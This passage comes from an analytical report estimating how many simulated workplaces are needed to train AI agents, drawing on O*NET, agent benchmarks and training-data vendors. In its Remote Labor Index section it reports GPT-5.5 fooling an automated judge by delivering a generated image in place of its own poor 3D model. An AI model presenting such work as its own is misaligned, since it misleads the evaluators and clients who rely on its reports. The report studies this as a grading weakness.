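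This suggests that a developer doesn't need a variant for every product. The training experiments are less encouraging, since models improved in some applications and hardly at all in others. But those models were small and may have been worse at using documentation than leading models. A leading model might need only a few products of each kind to learn to check what a command accepts.

### When the agent has to work out what a colleague means

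Calendar Gym also provides the clearest test of context. In its example, with four users and 11 calendars, the agent has to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. The grader checks the database to see whether Alice has the right role on the calendar called "bob-projects." Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the instruction gave the calendar's identifier, and 41% of the time when it described the calendar in words.

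The software, the firm and the correct result were the same in both cases. Bob may also have calendars called "bob-development" and "bob-personal," so the agent has to list the calendars, decide which one the instruction means and check before changing anything. Some agents used the first match, some repeated the same lookup, and others made up calendars. The information they needed was presumably available, so the 48-point drop happened mostly because agents didn't look for it properly.

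The evidence is thin, however. Turing reports these figures for a single scenario and doesn't identify the models or give the number of attempts. The figures date from February 2026, and newer models may do better. The maintainers of OpenEnv, the software that Calendar Gym runs on, repeat the result as roughly 90% and 40% in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), and attribute the drop to the agent having to work out the details itself.

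Other work supports this. GPT-5 scored lower on *GDPval* when the instructions were shortened. *AgentGym2*, a test framework based on real working tasks, argues that most benchmarks understate the difficulty of real work because they give agents ready-made tools and clean, complete instructions.

A direct comparison would give agents the same task in two forms, one generic and one with a particular company's software, rules and history. No published study appears to have done this across a range of jobs. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context and use the organisation's tools. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average.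 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including those two, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Epoch is one small research organisation. Its tasks are also hard for reasons besides missing context, so the results can't show how much better the models would have done on the same work with all the context written out.

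### Freelance work, where the client supplies the context

The Remote Labor Index tests the opposite case, in which the agent gets all the information it needs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects such as product designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis. They hired 358 freelancers, bought samples of past projects, and kept those that came with a brief, input files and a finished product (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The freelancer who did the work also provided the brief and the files, to ensure that they contained enough information to complete the project. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours because a few were very long.

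Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate, and it has risen quickly:

| When | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking of 10 November. The figure corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects, compared with 6 at the launch. Claude Opus 5.5 was next with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists matching scores for both.

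Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The limit at launch was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

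The results are evidence for a low m. The projects came from many clients with different requirements, and the agents had presumably never practised for any of them. If an agent can do two-fifths of such projects from a brief and a folder of files, a developer doesn't need to build a variant for each client whose requirements are in writing. The failures at the launch also had little to do with understanding the client. The most common were poor quality (45.6% of failed projects) and incomplete work (35.7%), which are problems of skill.

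But the selection of projects favours agents. The researchers excluded physical work, projects that required contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. Freelance work is also a special case, because clients can hire a stranger only for work they can describe in a brief. Work that depends on knowing the firm is more likely to stay with employees. The 41.3% is therefore better read as a measure of how well agents work when someone else has already collected the context.

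The index also shows how a grader could fail on firm-specific work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, where it matched the human verdicts. But it gave the newer GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of one made from its own poor 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice. A simulated company has the same problem if its grader reads a finished report without checking the records it should be based on.

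### What people carry from one employer to another

Labour economists have studied a similar question about people by asking whether pay rises with time at one employer or with time in one occupation. Topel (1991), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, estimated that ten years with the same employer raise a typical American man's pay by more than 25%. This suggests workers learn a lot that is useful only at their own firm.

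By contrast, *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2009) found that five years in an occupation went with 12% to 20% higher pay, while time with a particular employer mattered relatively little after accounting for experience in the occupation. If this is right, a payroll clerk who changes employer keeps most of her valuable skills, and a developer should expect a payroll agent to need training on fewer firms than kinds of work.

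*Firm-Specific Human Capital* (Lazear, 2009) offers a way to reconcile the two. In its model, every skill is useful at many firms, but each firm needs a different mix. One employer might need a clerk who knows tax law and a little programming, while another needs one who knows tax law and has good telephone manners. A developer could then cover many firms by teaching each skill in a few settings and varying the mix.

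But wage studies may understate how much workers learn about their own firm, because an employer has little reason to pay the full value of knowledge that no competitor would pay for. People pick up this knowledge over months by asking colleagues and making mistakes. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks would have to relearn it every time, even if it accounts for only a small part of a clerk's pay.

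### Simulated companies

Several data companies now build whole simulated firms to teach agents to find and use context. The best-known is Turing's Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer. Its fictional employees have salaries, performance reviews and personal lives, according to WOWO's summary of The Atlantic's report of 2 December 2026. The industry also hires former lawyers, bankers and consultants to write difficult cases. One case is a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 documents, including Medicaid records, internal letters and a death certificate.

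Documents like these let a builder hide a fact where a real employee would have to look for it. They also contain the writers' assumptions about work. Cirrus Sleep's employees burn out and rarely take holidays, and The Atlantic's report raises the concern that AI could pick up unhealthy norms from such companies. Companies created by the same writers may also resemble one another, as the generated payroll offices described earlier would, so 50 companies from one vendor could count as far fewer than 50 variants.

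Scale AI's product page *RL Environments* instead describes an environment made from the anonymised records of a real company, a mobile game studio with 51 employees. The records cover 2023 to 2026 and ten software systems. Scale AI has written more than 76 scenarios for them, in areas such as marketing, finance and product management, and the longest tasks take over 500 commands. Real records should include contradictions and half-finished decisions that a writer might not think of, but they contain only what people put in writing. Firms willing to hand over their records may also be better organised than most.

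Scale AI also sells reconstructions of an accounting firm, a mortgage broker and a logistics company, bringing the total to four companies and more than 2,000 tasks. By its own figures, training an open model with 27 billion parameters in the reconstructed companies raised the model's score by 13 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, and by 3 points on another benchmark, AutomationBench. The gap between the two gains suggests that the benefit depends on how closely the test resembles the training.

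Plato, a startup founded in 2025, builds its training environments around jobs instead of firms. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company copies the software and tasks of jobs in customer support, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration, and will pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. Plato grades both the agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules, so the training covers procedures too. Professionals can also include exceptions that no manual mentions, though mostly those of the places where they have worked. Other companies are collecting material on a larger scale, and micro1, which trains AI models, plans to spend $1 billion on company data to build similar environments.

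### How many simulated companies would be enough

The number depends on which combinations of workplace features an agent has to practise. Suppose payroll work has five common programs, four ways of approving overtime and three kinds of record-keeping. If the agent has to practise every combination, m is 5 × 4 × 3, or 60. If it needs to see every pair of features together at least once, 20 mock offices are enough. If it needs to see each feature only once, five are enough, because each office can use a different program while the overtime approval and record-keeping also vary.

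Based on the exponents that He and colleagues fitted, described at the beginning, halving the part of the error that training can remove would take about 5 times as many environments if each had a new application, 12 times as many if each had a new structure, and about 20,000 times as many if only the content changed. The exact values are uncertain, but their ranking implies that adding a second payroll program would help far more than adding another set of employees to the first.

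A reasonable working range for m is therefore 1 to 20, with 5 as a middle value. The low end applies if a leading model can already adapt to any well-documented workplace by reading its documentation, and the high end applies if the model must practise most pairs of features. This range is based more on the examples above than on measurement.

One simulated company can include variants of many jobs. Shao and colleagues' strictest filter left 287 occupations that people do on computers. If an agent has to train on each occupation at five firms, and each simulated company includes ten occupations, the developer needs 287 × 5 / 10, or about 144 companies. Training on each occupation at one firm would take about 29 companies, and at 20 firms it would take 574. The total would be higher if jobs were spread unevenly, as they are in real companies. Nearly every company would have an accountant but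 few would have an actuary, so the developer would need to build extra companies around the rarer occupations.

Jeong and Yoon's system has generated more companies than any of these totals, but a language model wrote them all, so they may differ less from one another than five real firms do. To find out, a developer could train agents in 1, 5, 20 and 100 mock accounting firms and test them on a real accounting firm's records, prepared by another team. If the score stopped rising after five firms, m for accounting would be about 5. Scale AI's published results cover only one set of companies, so they give a single point on the curve of score against number of firms.

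## Audits of the inventory: work that O*NET does not list

Every count so far starts from O*NET, so it misses any work that O*NET leaves out. Only some of this work would add to the number of environments. If payroll clerks do something that their entry doesn't mention, a builder can usually add training tasks for it to an existing payroll office environment, but a new environment is needed when O*NET omits a whole kind of workplace.

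The fullest audit is the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), in which an expert panel traced how the Department of Labor built O*NET and asked users what it lacked. Users disagreed about how finely O*NET should divide occupations. Human resources managers wanted narrower occupations, because the broad entries didn't match the jobs they had to fill. The Social Security Administration found the entries too coarse for deciding disability claims. State labour market analysts wanted O*NET to stay close to the federal list of occupations, because official wage data exist only for that list. The panel couldn't agree either. A longer list may describe the same work in smaller pieces, so length is a poor measure of completeness.

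### New job titles and new tasks

The economist David Autor and his co-authors estimate that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. If new titles appeared at a steady rate over those 78 years, a ten-year-old list would lack the titles of about 11% of workers. This probably overstates the missing work, since a new title often names a specialty within an older occupation.

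O*NET's history shows that job titles are only loosely connected to work. Between 2006 and 2009 its list grew from 949 occupations to 1,102. The National Research Council reports that the additions were "new and emerging" occupations, and that most came from splitting an existing occupation or one of the "all other" categories. The 2010 revision of the federal classification added only ten of these or similar occupations. The committee in charge of the revision rejected many others because neither the Bureau of Labor Statistics nor the Census Bureau could have collected data on them.

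The number of occupations for which O*NET collects data has fallen from 965 in 2009 to 923 now, but the economy didn't lose 42 kinds of work in that time. An estimate that uses occupations as its unit therefore changes when occupations are reclassified as well as when work changes.

New tasks within an existing occupation are less of a problem for counting environments. To cover the drone-related tasks that O*NET identified for 55 occupations, a builder could write one simulated program for planning drone flights and add it to the environments for occupations such as surveyors, farm managers and insurance adjusters. That would require new software and many new training tasks, but may not require 55 new environments.

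### Entries that describe older versions of the work

By 2015, O*NET had published data for 940 occupations and had updated 509 of them more than once, according to its *ONET Supporting Statement* (2015). The other 431, or 46%, had been updated at most once, although the survey had been running for well over a decade.

The National Research Council attributes the delay to a trade-off. With a fixed budget, O*NET can survey more workers per occupation, divide the list into more occupations, or return to each occupation sooner, but improving one means cutting back on another. The panel found little evidence that O*NET's managers had weighed these choices carefully. The managers seemed to have prioritized keeping every category of question, including many that overlap. "Problem solving," for example, appears in four separate questionnaires.

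Some of the content was old when O*NET began. Its predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, relied on analysts who visited workplaces, and it had a bias towards manufacturing. For O*NET's first field test, in the 1990s, the developers took between 7 and 30 tasks per occupation from the dictionary. They asked workers to rate these tasks and write in any that were missing, so a task that the dictionary's analysts had overlooked could get onto the list only if a worker added it.

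Old entries make the count less precise more than they raise it. "Compute wages and deductions" described payroll work accurately before computers and still does. The software has changed, but m already allows for differences in software. The risk is greater in occupations where the work itself is changing. If programmers come to spend most of their time checking code that an AI system wrote, an old list might still give the right number of environments, but it will lead a builder to simulate writing code when employers need people to review it.

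### Hand-offs and exceptions

Suppose a bank rejects an employee's pay on a Friday afternoon. The payroll clerk finds that the account number is wrong, asks the finance manager to approve an emergency payment, and marks the record so that the next payroll run doesn't pay the employee twice. This involves several of the clerk's listed tasks, but the hard part is combining them under time pressure and getting another person to act.

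Hua and colleagues argue that labels for tasks and occupations miss this part of work. They draw on older research into how people coordinate, including a study of ship navigation teams in which no one member knew everything needed to steer. On their account, a piece of work is complete only when the next person can check it and use it. A correct figure with no source is unfinished, because a reviewer can't verify it. An auditor can't check a database update if nobody recorded which fields changed. The same table of numbers might be the last step of an analysis or a check within an audit, and it would have to meet different standards in each.

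O*NET covers coordination only in general terms. Workers rate how important it is to communicate with colleagues or coordinate other people's activities, but they don't report who needs what from whom. O*NET's designers also planned to describe the organisations people work in, using 35 characteristics such as size, leadership and the autonomy of workers, but a National Research Council panel found that O*NET collected no data on any of them. The panel asked whether an economics professor at a large research university does the same job as one at a small liberal arts college and, if not, whether O*NET could record the difference.

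Hand-offs between occupations could raise the number of environments, but only if builders simulate them one at a time. If each of the 923 occupations regularly exchanges work with five others, there are about 2,300 pairs, so building one environment per pair would take two and a half times as many environments as building one per occupation. A simulated company with ten occupations contains 45 pairs, though, so the 93 companies needed to include every occupation once would contain almost 4,200. Some pairs that exchange work would still be split between companies, because accountants work with nearly everyone and actuaries with few people, but a builder who groups occupations sensibly could cover most hand-offs with a modest number of extra companies.

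Exceptions mostly add training tasks. They also make each environment larger, because the rejected payment can't happen in a mock office that has payroll software but no bank or finance manager.

### Combinations of tasks

Official statistics group workers with similar jobs into one occupation, but *2010 SOC system* (2010), an article on the federal classification, notes that the exact set of tasks is often unique to each worker. O*NET's published figures don't show these combinations. If two tasks each apply to half of the workers in an occupation, the same half might do both, as part of one kind of job, or each worker might do only one, which would make two kinds of job.

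O*NET's survey data could settle many such cases, because each respondent rates the occupation's whole task list. But O*NET publishes averages and percentages instead of individual answers. The National Research Council recommended giving qualified researchers access to the individual answers, with privacy safeguards. With that access, a builder could see which tasks the same people do and design a mock job around them.

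Even complete answers wouldn't show the order of the work. A payroll clerk has to collect time sheets before calculating pay and calculate pay before filing tax returns, but O*NET lists these tasks separately. The 21 payroll task statements form 210 possible pairs. Only some of these matter, and one simulated office could host them all. The number of training tasks might therefore grow tenfold while the number of environments stayed at one.

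Combinations of tasks affect environments more when a job spans several occupations. In a small firm, one person may run the payroll, keep the books and order supplies. If each of these occupations has a separate environment, an agent gets no practice in deciding which task to do first when all three are due on the same day. Connecting the three environments would provide that practice and leave fewer, larger environments.

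### Judgement about what counts as good work

An auditor who finds a $4,000 discrepancy has to decide whether it is a typing error, a sign of fraud or too small to mention. O*NET can list "examine records," but the skill is in knowing which discrepancies to pursue, and experienced auditors may struggle to explain how they know.

The advisers who proposed O*NET in 1993 recommended that it include performance standards and critical outcomes for each occupation, but the National Research Council noted in 2010 that nobody had carried this out. This matters for training because a grader needs a standard, which a task statement doesn't supply. O*NET's survey asks what level of an ability people need "to perform" their job, but the Council's panel pointed out that this could mean doing the job barely, adequately or very well.

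Attempts to measure judgement directly have been vague. For example, O*NET's scale for the skill "Systems Evaluation" gives raters three examples: working out why a colleague missed a deadline (level 2), understanding why a client is unhappy (level 4), and evaluating the performance of a computer system (level 6). The panel couldn't think of a measure that would clearly rank evaluating the computer system above understanding the client.

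Adding unlisted tasks that depend on judgement to the inventory doesn't change the number of environments that a developer can build if no available grader can score those tasks. For example, if an occupation has 20 listed tasks and a grader can score 12 of them, c is 60%. Adding five unlisted judgement tasks that no available grader can score raises U from 20 to 25 and lowers c to 12/25, or 48%. The product U × c is 12 in both cases, but the environments cover less of the job than the original list suggested.

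### Work outside the surveyed occupations

O*NET has 93 titles for which it collects no data. If each needed its own environment, the number of occupations to cover would rise by 10%. The real increase is probably smaller, because some of these titles exist only to keep O*NET in line with the federal list. In 2009, for example, O*NET listed nuclear technicians without data, although it had data on the two narrower occupations that the title covers.

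O*NET has a real gap in military work, because it lists military occupations but leaves data on them to the armed forces. An army supply officer's work may resemble a civilian logistics manager's, but it involves different software, rules and consequences. O*NET also finds most of its respondents through employers, so it probably under-represents temporary and casual workers. Because it describes occupations, it leaves out unpaid work, such as managing a parent's medical appointments or filing a household's taxes. An agent for consumers would need to practise these tasks, but an estimate based on wages would exclude them.

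Work outside the United States is a larger gap. Researchers have often applied O*NET's descriptions to other countries. According to the National Research Council, Goos, Manning and Salomons used them to study employment in many of the world's richer economies. This is reasonable for comparing broad types of work, because German and American payroll clerks both calculate deductions. But foreign work mainly raises m, because German payroll involves different taxes, insurance schemes and software, and an agent trained only on American payroll would also need to practice on further variants.

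It is tempting to get a better value of U by switching to an international list, but the lists differ mainly in how finely they divide work:

| Inventory | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Job titles that O*NET's occupations represent | over 55,000 |
| *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, 1991 | over 12,000 |
| ESCO, the European Union's classification | about 3,000 occupations |
| O*NET occupations with data | 923 |
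| US federal classification, 2010 | 840 |
| ISCO-08, the international standard | 436 groups |

ESCO lists more than three times as many occupations as O*NET, but Europe is unlikely to have three times as many kinds of work. ESCO describes occupations mainly by the skills and knowledge they require, of which it lists almost 14,000. This helps employers match people to jobs, but someone building a training environment needs to know what a worker starts with and has to produce. ISCO is useful for comparing employment across countries but too broad for designing environments.

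### What other sources add

Surveys of individual workers can show how much people in the same occupation differ. The National Research Council names two American examples, Michael Handel's STAMP survey and the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative. Both had small samples and no plans for regular repeats. Germany and Britain have surveyed workers repeatedly over one or two decades, so researchers can track how tasks change over time. The Council still concluded that O*NET had no close substitute as a description of American jobs.

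Job advertisements include new job titles and software sooner than O*NET does. They could also show how many employers ask for a program, whereas O*NET's software lists don't show whether 5% or 95% of workers in an occupation use it. But an advert describes the person an employer wants to hire, and may list "attention to detail" without mentioning that the last clerk spent every Monday correcting time sheets. Many vacancies are also never posted on a public website, especially in firms that promote their own staff.

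Time-use diaries measure how long people spend on activities, which O*NET does not. Respondents to the American Time Use Survey account for a whole day, but the survey records most paid work as a single activity. Its data can therefore show how long a clerk worked and how long she spent on her family's paperwork in the evening, but not how she divided her working day between payroll and tax returns.

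Workflow recordings, which log what people do on their computers, come closest to what a builder needs. They show the order of steps, the time each step takes and how often someone goes back to correct an error, but not the reasons behind these actions. If a clerk stops, phones a supervisor and then changes an entry, the recording shows a pause and a new number. A builder would have to ask the clerk what happened during the pause, and would need enough recordings to include problems that come up once a year.

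### Whether a rough list is good enough

One could argue that these gaps matter little when estimating the number of environments. If O*NET lacks 11% of occupations because it is out of date, and each of the 93 titles without data needs an environment, the total would rise from 923 to about 1,140, or by just under a quarter. That error would be small next to the uncertainty in m, which has a working range of 1 to 20.

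Some evidence supports the reply when the ratings are used to rank occupations. About 40% of the 239 items in O*NET's general questionnaires correlate with workers' pay at more than 0.30, even though many of the questions are vague, so the ratings do contain information about jobs. This test doesn't cover the task lists, however. Ratings can rank occupations even if their exact values mean little, but a count of tasks is wrong if any tasks are missing.

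Wang and colleagues also caution that their estimates of employment by work activity approximate how important each activity is across the labour market, and are not counts of the people who do it. A developer could use them to compare activities, but not to work out how many workers an agent could replace.

The reply is weakest for estimates of how much of a job is suitable for training, because the omissions aren't random. Routine tasks with a clear product are easy to describe in a sentence, while exceptions, negotiation and judgement are hard to describe and also hard to grade. Scores based on the listed tasks will therefore tend to be too high. The error is probably larger for managers than for data entry keyers, so it can also change how occupations rank.

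The missing tasks also matter when a developer treats the list as a definition of the whole job. Suppose payroll clerks spend 85% of their time on tasks O*NET lists and 15% on problems it doesn't, and an agent learns to do every listed task perfectly. A company with seven clerks would have about one clerk's worth of work left, and a company with one clerk would still need six hours a week from someone who understands payroll.

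## Estimates of the total, published and worked

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the number of environments that starts from a list of human work. The published positions start from computing budgets, the business of selling training data, or a view of how people learn. They differ mostly on how far an agent's skill carries over to new work and new firms, which is also the least certain part of the formula.

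### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues, of Mechanize, speak of thousands of environments without giving an exact number. Their figure of 10,000 years of practice comes from scaling up a known training run, that of DeepSeek-R1:

1. R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each for a person, that is 50,000 hours, or about six years of work around the clock.
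2. The reinforcement learning stage used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Each year of human task time therefore absorbed about 10^23 FLOP.
3. A budget comparable to what leading developers spend on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text, would be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At R1's rate, this would absorb 6,000 years of task time.

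Barnett and colleagues round this up to 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. Their last step assumes that future runs will repeat each task about as often as R1 did, and they acknowledge that there is little data on this. With the same amount of computing, a lab that made twice as many attempts per task would use up half as many years of distinct tasks.

The result is the amount of practice a budget could pay for, which may be far from what an agent needs. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or about 17,500 hours of distinct tasks in each of 5,000 environments. A payroll clerk works 2,080 hours a year, so a mock payroll office would have to offer more than eight years of a clerk's work without repeating a task. Payroll work repeats every week or month, so the environment's builders would probably run out of new tasks long before that.

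Software has much more distinct work, which helps explain why Barnett and colleagues propose training models to rebuild existing programs. They describe this as a possible intermediate step.

### A total that keeps moving

In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, Foody (2025), Mercor's chief executive, argues for the company's view that demand for human trainers will last, but does not estimate the total number of environments.

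His main evidence is a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes that a leading agent made while using a software tool. At first everyone could find some, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, and all 100 could find mistakes again.

This anecdote comes from a company with an interest in the answer, but it fits what benchmark builders have found about longer tasks. It is better evidence about training tasks than about environments. Mercor made the work longer and added tools, and it could have done both in the same simulated office without changing the number of kinds of work on the list.

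Foody also compares filing taxes once with teaching an AI model to file them, which has to happen only once for everybody. If that is right, each field should eventually need fewer new environments, and demand will last only if people keep finding new or harder work to teach. Foody's claim is about how long developers will keep adding environments, whereas the formula estimates how many today's work requires.

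Mechanize and Mercor sell training environments, so neither would gain from a finding that a few dozen are enough. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers to build environments.

### Whether a long list is a bad sign

Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people don't rehearse every program they might ever use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them beforehand on checkable outcomes is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is some way off.

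*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was an ordinary image classification problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, that the biologist's job contains many other small tasks of this kind, and that nobody would build a separate training process for each one. In the formula's terms, he thinks the numbers of units and variants are both so large that no list could cover even one job.

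Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the present effort to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Millidge thinks the need for so many expert-made examples is a sign that models still lack the core of human learning.

One reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is more efficient than having each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company. A reader of the essay suggested that training in enough diverse environments might teach agents to work out new situations on their own, much as pretraining gave models common sense. The same reader argued that a large group of AI agents could notice which skills they lacked and build the environments themselves. The group might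 need a thousand times more data than a person, but thousands of copies would be collecting it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered differently on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that there was a puzzle but called it a "red herring" to single out reinforcement learning, because pretraining raises the same question.

The best agent completed two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index without having practised for those clients, which counts against the strongest form of Patel's argument. The small models in the transfer experiments are closer to his description. Even if he is right about why the list is long, that may not help a developer who has to work with today's methods.

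His later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, speculatively proposes that an agent build a simulation of the workplace where it is already employed and practise in it, a process he calls dreaming. There could then be more environments than workplaces, but a developer would need to build only enough of them in advance to make the agent useful on its first day.

The closest thing to a later numerical estimate is the same essay's claim that the labs are betting on millions of tasks across thousands of environments, which implies roughly a thousand training tasks per environment. Redwood Research's figures describe what a budget would buy. Neither source counts the work that the environments would need to cover.

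### Values for the formula

The formula multiplies the units of work in an inventory (U) by the share that people do on computers (d), the share that a grader can score (c) and the number of variants (m). It then divides the result by the number of units one environment covers (r).

We can write r as k × t, where k is the number of units of work that one setting hosts, and t is the number of settings' worth of work that an agent learns by practising in one, since skills can carry over to other settings. For example, an office that hosts 17 task statements covers 85 if t is 5.

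| Term | Value giving fewest environments | Middle | Value giving most | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 56% | 56% | 56% | the physical test of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink; assumed to hold for activities as well as statements |
| c | 25% | 50% | 75% | ratings of how easily a grader can check tasks, and training with rubrics; the cut-offs are a judgement |
| m | 1 | 5 | 20 | assumed, from examples of how firms differ |
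| k, general activities | 14 | 14 | 14 | O*NET's payroll entry; assumed typical |
| k, detailed activities and statements | 17 | 17 | 17 | O*NET's payroll entry and a rough reading of it; assumed typical |
| t | 24 | 5 | 1.3 | for 24 and 5, a fitted exponent with assumed success rates; for 1.3, an experiment with games, shopping and search |

The two larger values of t come from the curve that used He and colleagues' exponent for new applications. They correspond to an agent that succeeds on 61% or 70% of tasks in occupations it hasn't practised. Xi and colleagues' results imply the value of 1.3.

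### Three inventories, three answers

The middle calculation for task statements is

N = 10,045 × 0.5 × 5 / (17 × 5) = 295

The 10,045 is the number left on O*NET's list after the physical test, so it already includes d. The middle values of m and t are both 5, so they cancel. The answer is therefore the number of payroll-sized offices needed to host half of the digital statements once each.

| Inventory | Digital units | Fewest | Middle | Most |
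|---|---|---|---|---|
| General activities (41) | 23 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Detailed activities (2,087) | 1,169 | 1 | 34 | 793 |
| Digital task statements | 10,045 | 6 | 295 | 6,818 |

Three of the entries shown as 1 are actually fractions. The smallest, for general activities, is 0.02. A result this small means that the inventory is too coarse for the question, because a single office involves so many of the general activities that, by the formula, a fiftieth of it is enough to teach them all.

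Counting detailed activities already assumes that skill carries over from one setting to another, so dividing by t counts that carry-over twice. The 34 would be a fair estimate only if the activity labels marked out real skills and those skills also spread widely between labels. Counting task statements doesn't assume any carry-over, so the calculations below use that row.

Even this row is probably too low, because the formula reduces the number of environments in proportion to c. If a grader can score only half of the tasks in every office job, the formula halves the number of environments, but a builder still needs an office for each job and just writes fewer training tasks for it. Of O*NET's rated occupations, 847 have some digital work. With one setting for each, and with m and t still cancelling, the middle answer is 847. The true effect of c lies between the two calculations, since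 some occupations may have no digital task that a grader can score. The middle estimate is therefore roughly 300 to 850 simulated settings.

### Which term moves the answer most

The table below starts from 295 and changes one term at a time.

| Term changed | Value giving fewest | Result | Value giving most | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k, statements per setting | 170 | 30 | 6 | 837 | 28 |
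| m, variants | 1 | 59 | 20 | 1,182 | 20 |
| t, carry-over between settings | 24 | 62 | 1.3 | 1,136 | 18 |
| digital statements | 2,131 | 63 | 10,045 | 295 | 5 |
| c, share a grader can score | 25% | 148 | 75% | 443 | 3 |

The range for k is the widest, but much of it depends on what counts as one environment. The value of 170 counts a whole mock company as one environment, although the company contains ten jobs as rich as the payroll clerk's. Someone has to build all ten jobs however they are counted. The value of 6 is the number of digital statements that a grader could score in an average occupation if it could score half of them.

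There is some evidence that combining settings also helps training. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, describes a comparison in which researchers trained the same model on 1,000 demonstrations, either from environments with a single software service or from environments that combined several. It reports success rates on the benchmark AutomationBench of 12.83% after training on the single-service environments and 33.33% after training on the combined ones. The model learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the result still suggests that a count of separate applications, each in its own environment, would understate what a developer gains by connecting them.

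Among the terms that depend on facts about work and models, m and t matter most, and by about the same amount. They probably also move together, since a model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar firm is likely to cope better with an unfamiliar occupation too. If m is 1 and t is 24, the middle estimate of 295 falls to 12. If m is 20 and t is 1.3, it rises to 4,545. Uncertainty about how well an agent adapts to work it hasn't practised can therefore change the estimate almost 400-fold, while the choice of digital filter changes it fivefold.

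Patel disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about this quantity, and the formula doesn't favour either side. The estimate of 12 is far below the thousands of environments that even Mechanize expects, because it sets t to 24, which means accepting an agent that fails at 39% of tasks in new occupations. Requiring 75% success makes t equal to 1, and the middle estimate becomes about 1,500. Requiring 85% makes the number infinite, because the curve has an assumed ceiling of 80%, however much of this training the agent gets. Nobody has measured where that ceiling is.

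### Covering 80% of pay

A developer who cares more about covering US pay than about completeness can leave out most of the list. By the earlier extrapolation from wage statistics, about 230 of the 830 occupations account for 80% of US pay, and about 80 account for half. At 20 statements per occupation, 56% of them digital, the 230 occupations have about 2,600 digital statements.

| Target | Environments, by the formula | Environments, one office per occupation | Share of US pay for the work covered |
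|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 295 | 847 | 28% |
| Occupations with 80% of pay | 76 | 230 | 22% |
| Occupations with 50% of pay | 26 | 80 | 14% |

Aiming to cover 80% of pay cuts the number of environments by about three-quarters. The estimate of 76 could range from 2 to about 1,750 at the extreme values of the other terms. Work activities have no matching calculation because nobody has published how pay is spread over them.

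The last column is much lower than the targets because even the best-paid occupations include physical tasks and tasks that no grader can score. Its figures are based on dividing pay evenly among an occupation's statements and counting half of the digital ones as gradable. The actual share could be higher because management and software jobs have more digital work than average, or lower because a chief executive's most valuable hours are probably among the hardest to grade.

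The saving may also be smaller than three-quarters, because several of the largest occupations by pay are very broad. If the 230 occupations needed an average of ten variants each instead of five, the 76 would become 152.

### How many training tasks exist already

The estimates above count settings, while the largest public collections count training tasks. The number of tasks per setting ranges from ten in *Agent World Model* to about 500 in Scale AI's reconstructed companies, so 300 to 850 settings would hold roughly 3,000 to 425,000 tasks.

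Prime Intellect's collection of about 365,000 tasks is near the top of that range. By number alone, the public supply of training tasks could already be enough for the middle estimate, but all of it is in the three technical fields described earlier. The company also hosts about 135,000 prebuilt software images, the packages from which a training run starts each attempt at a task. Counting each image as an environment would give a total more than a hundred times the middle estimate, even though almost all of the 847 occupations would have none.

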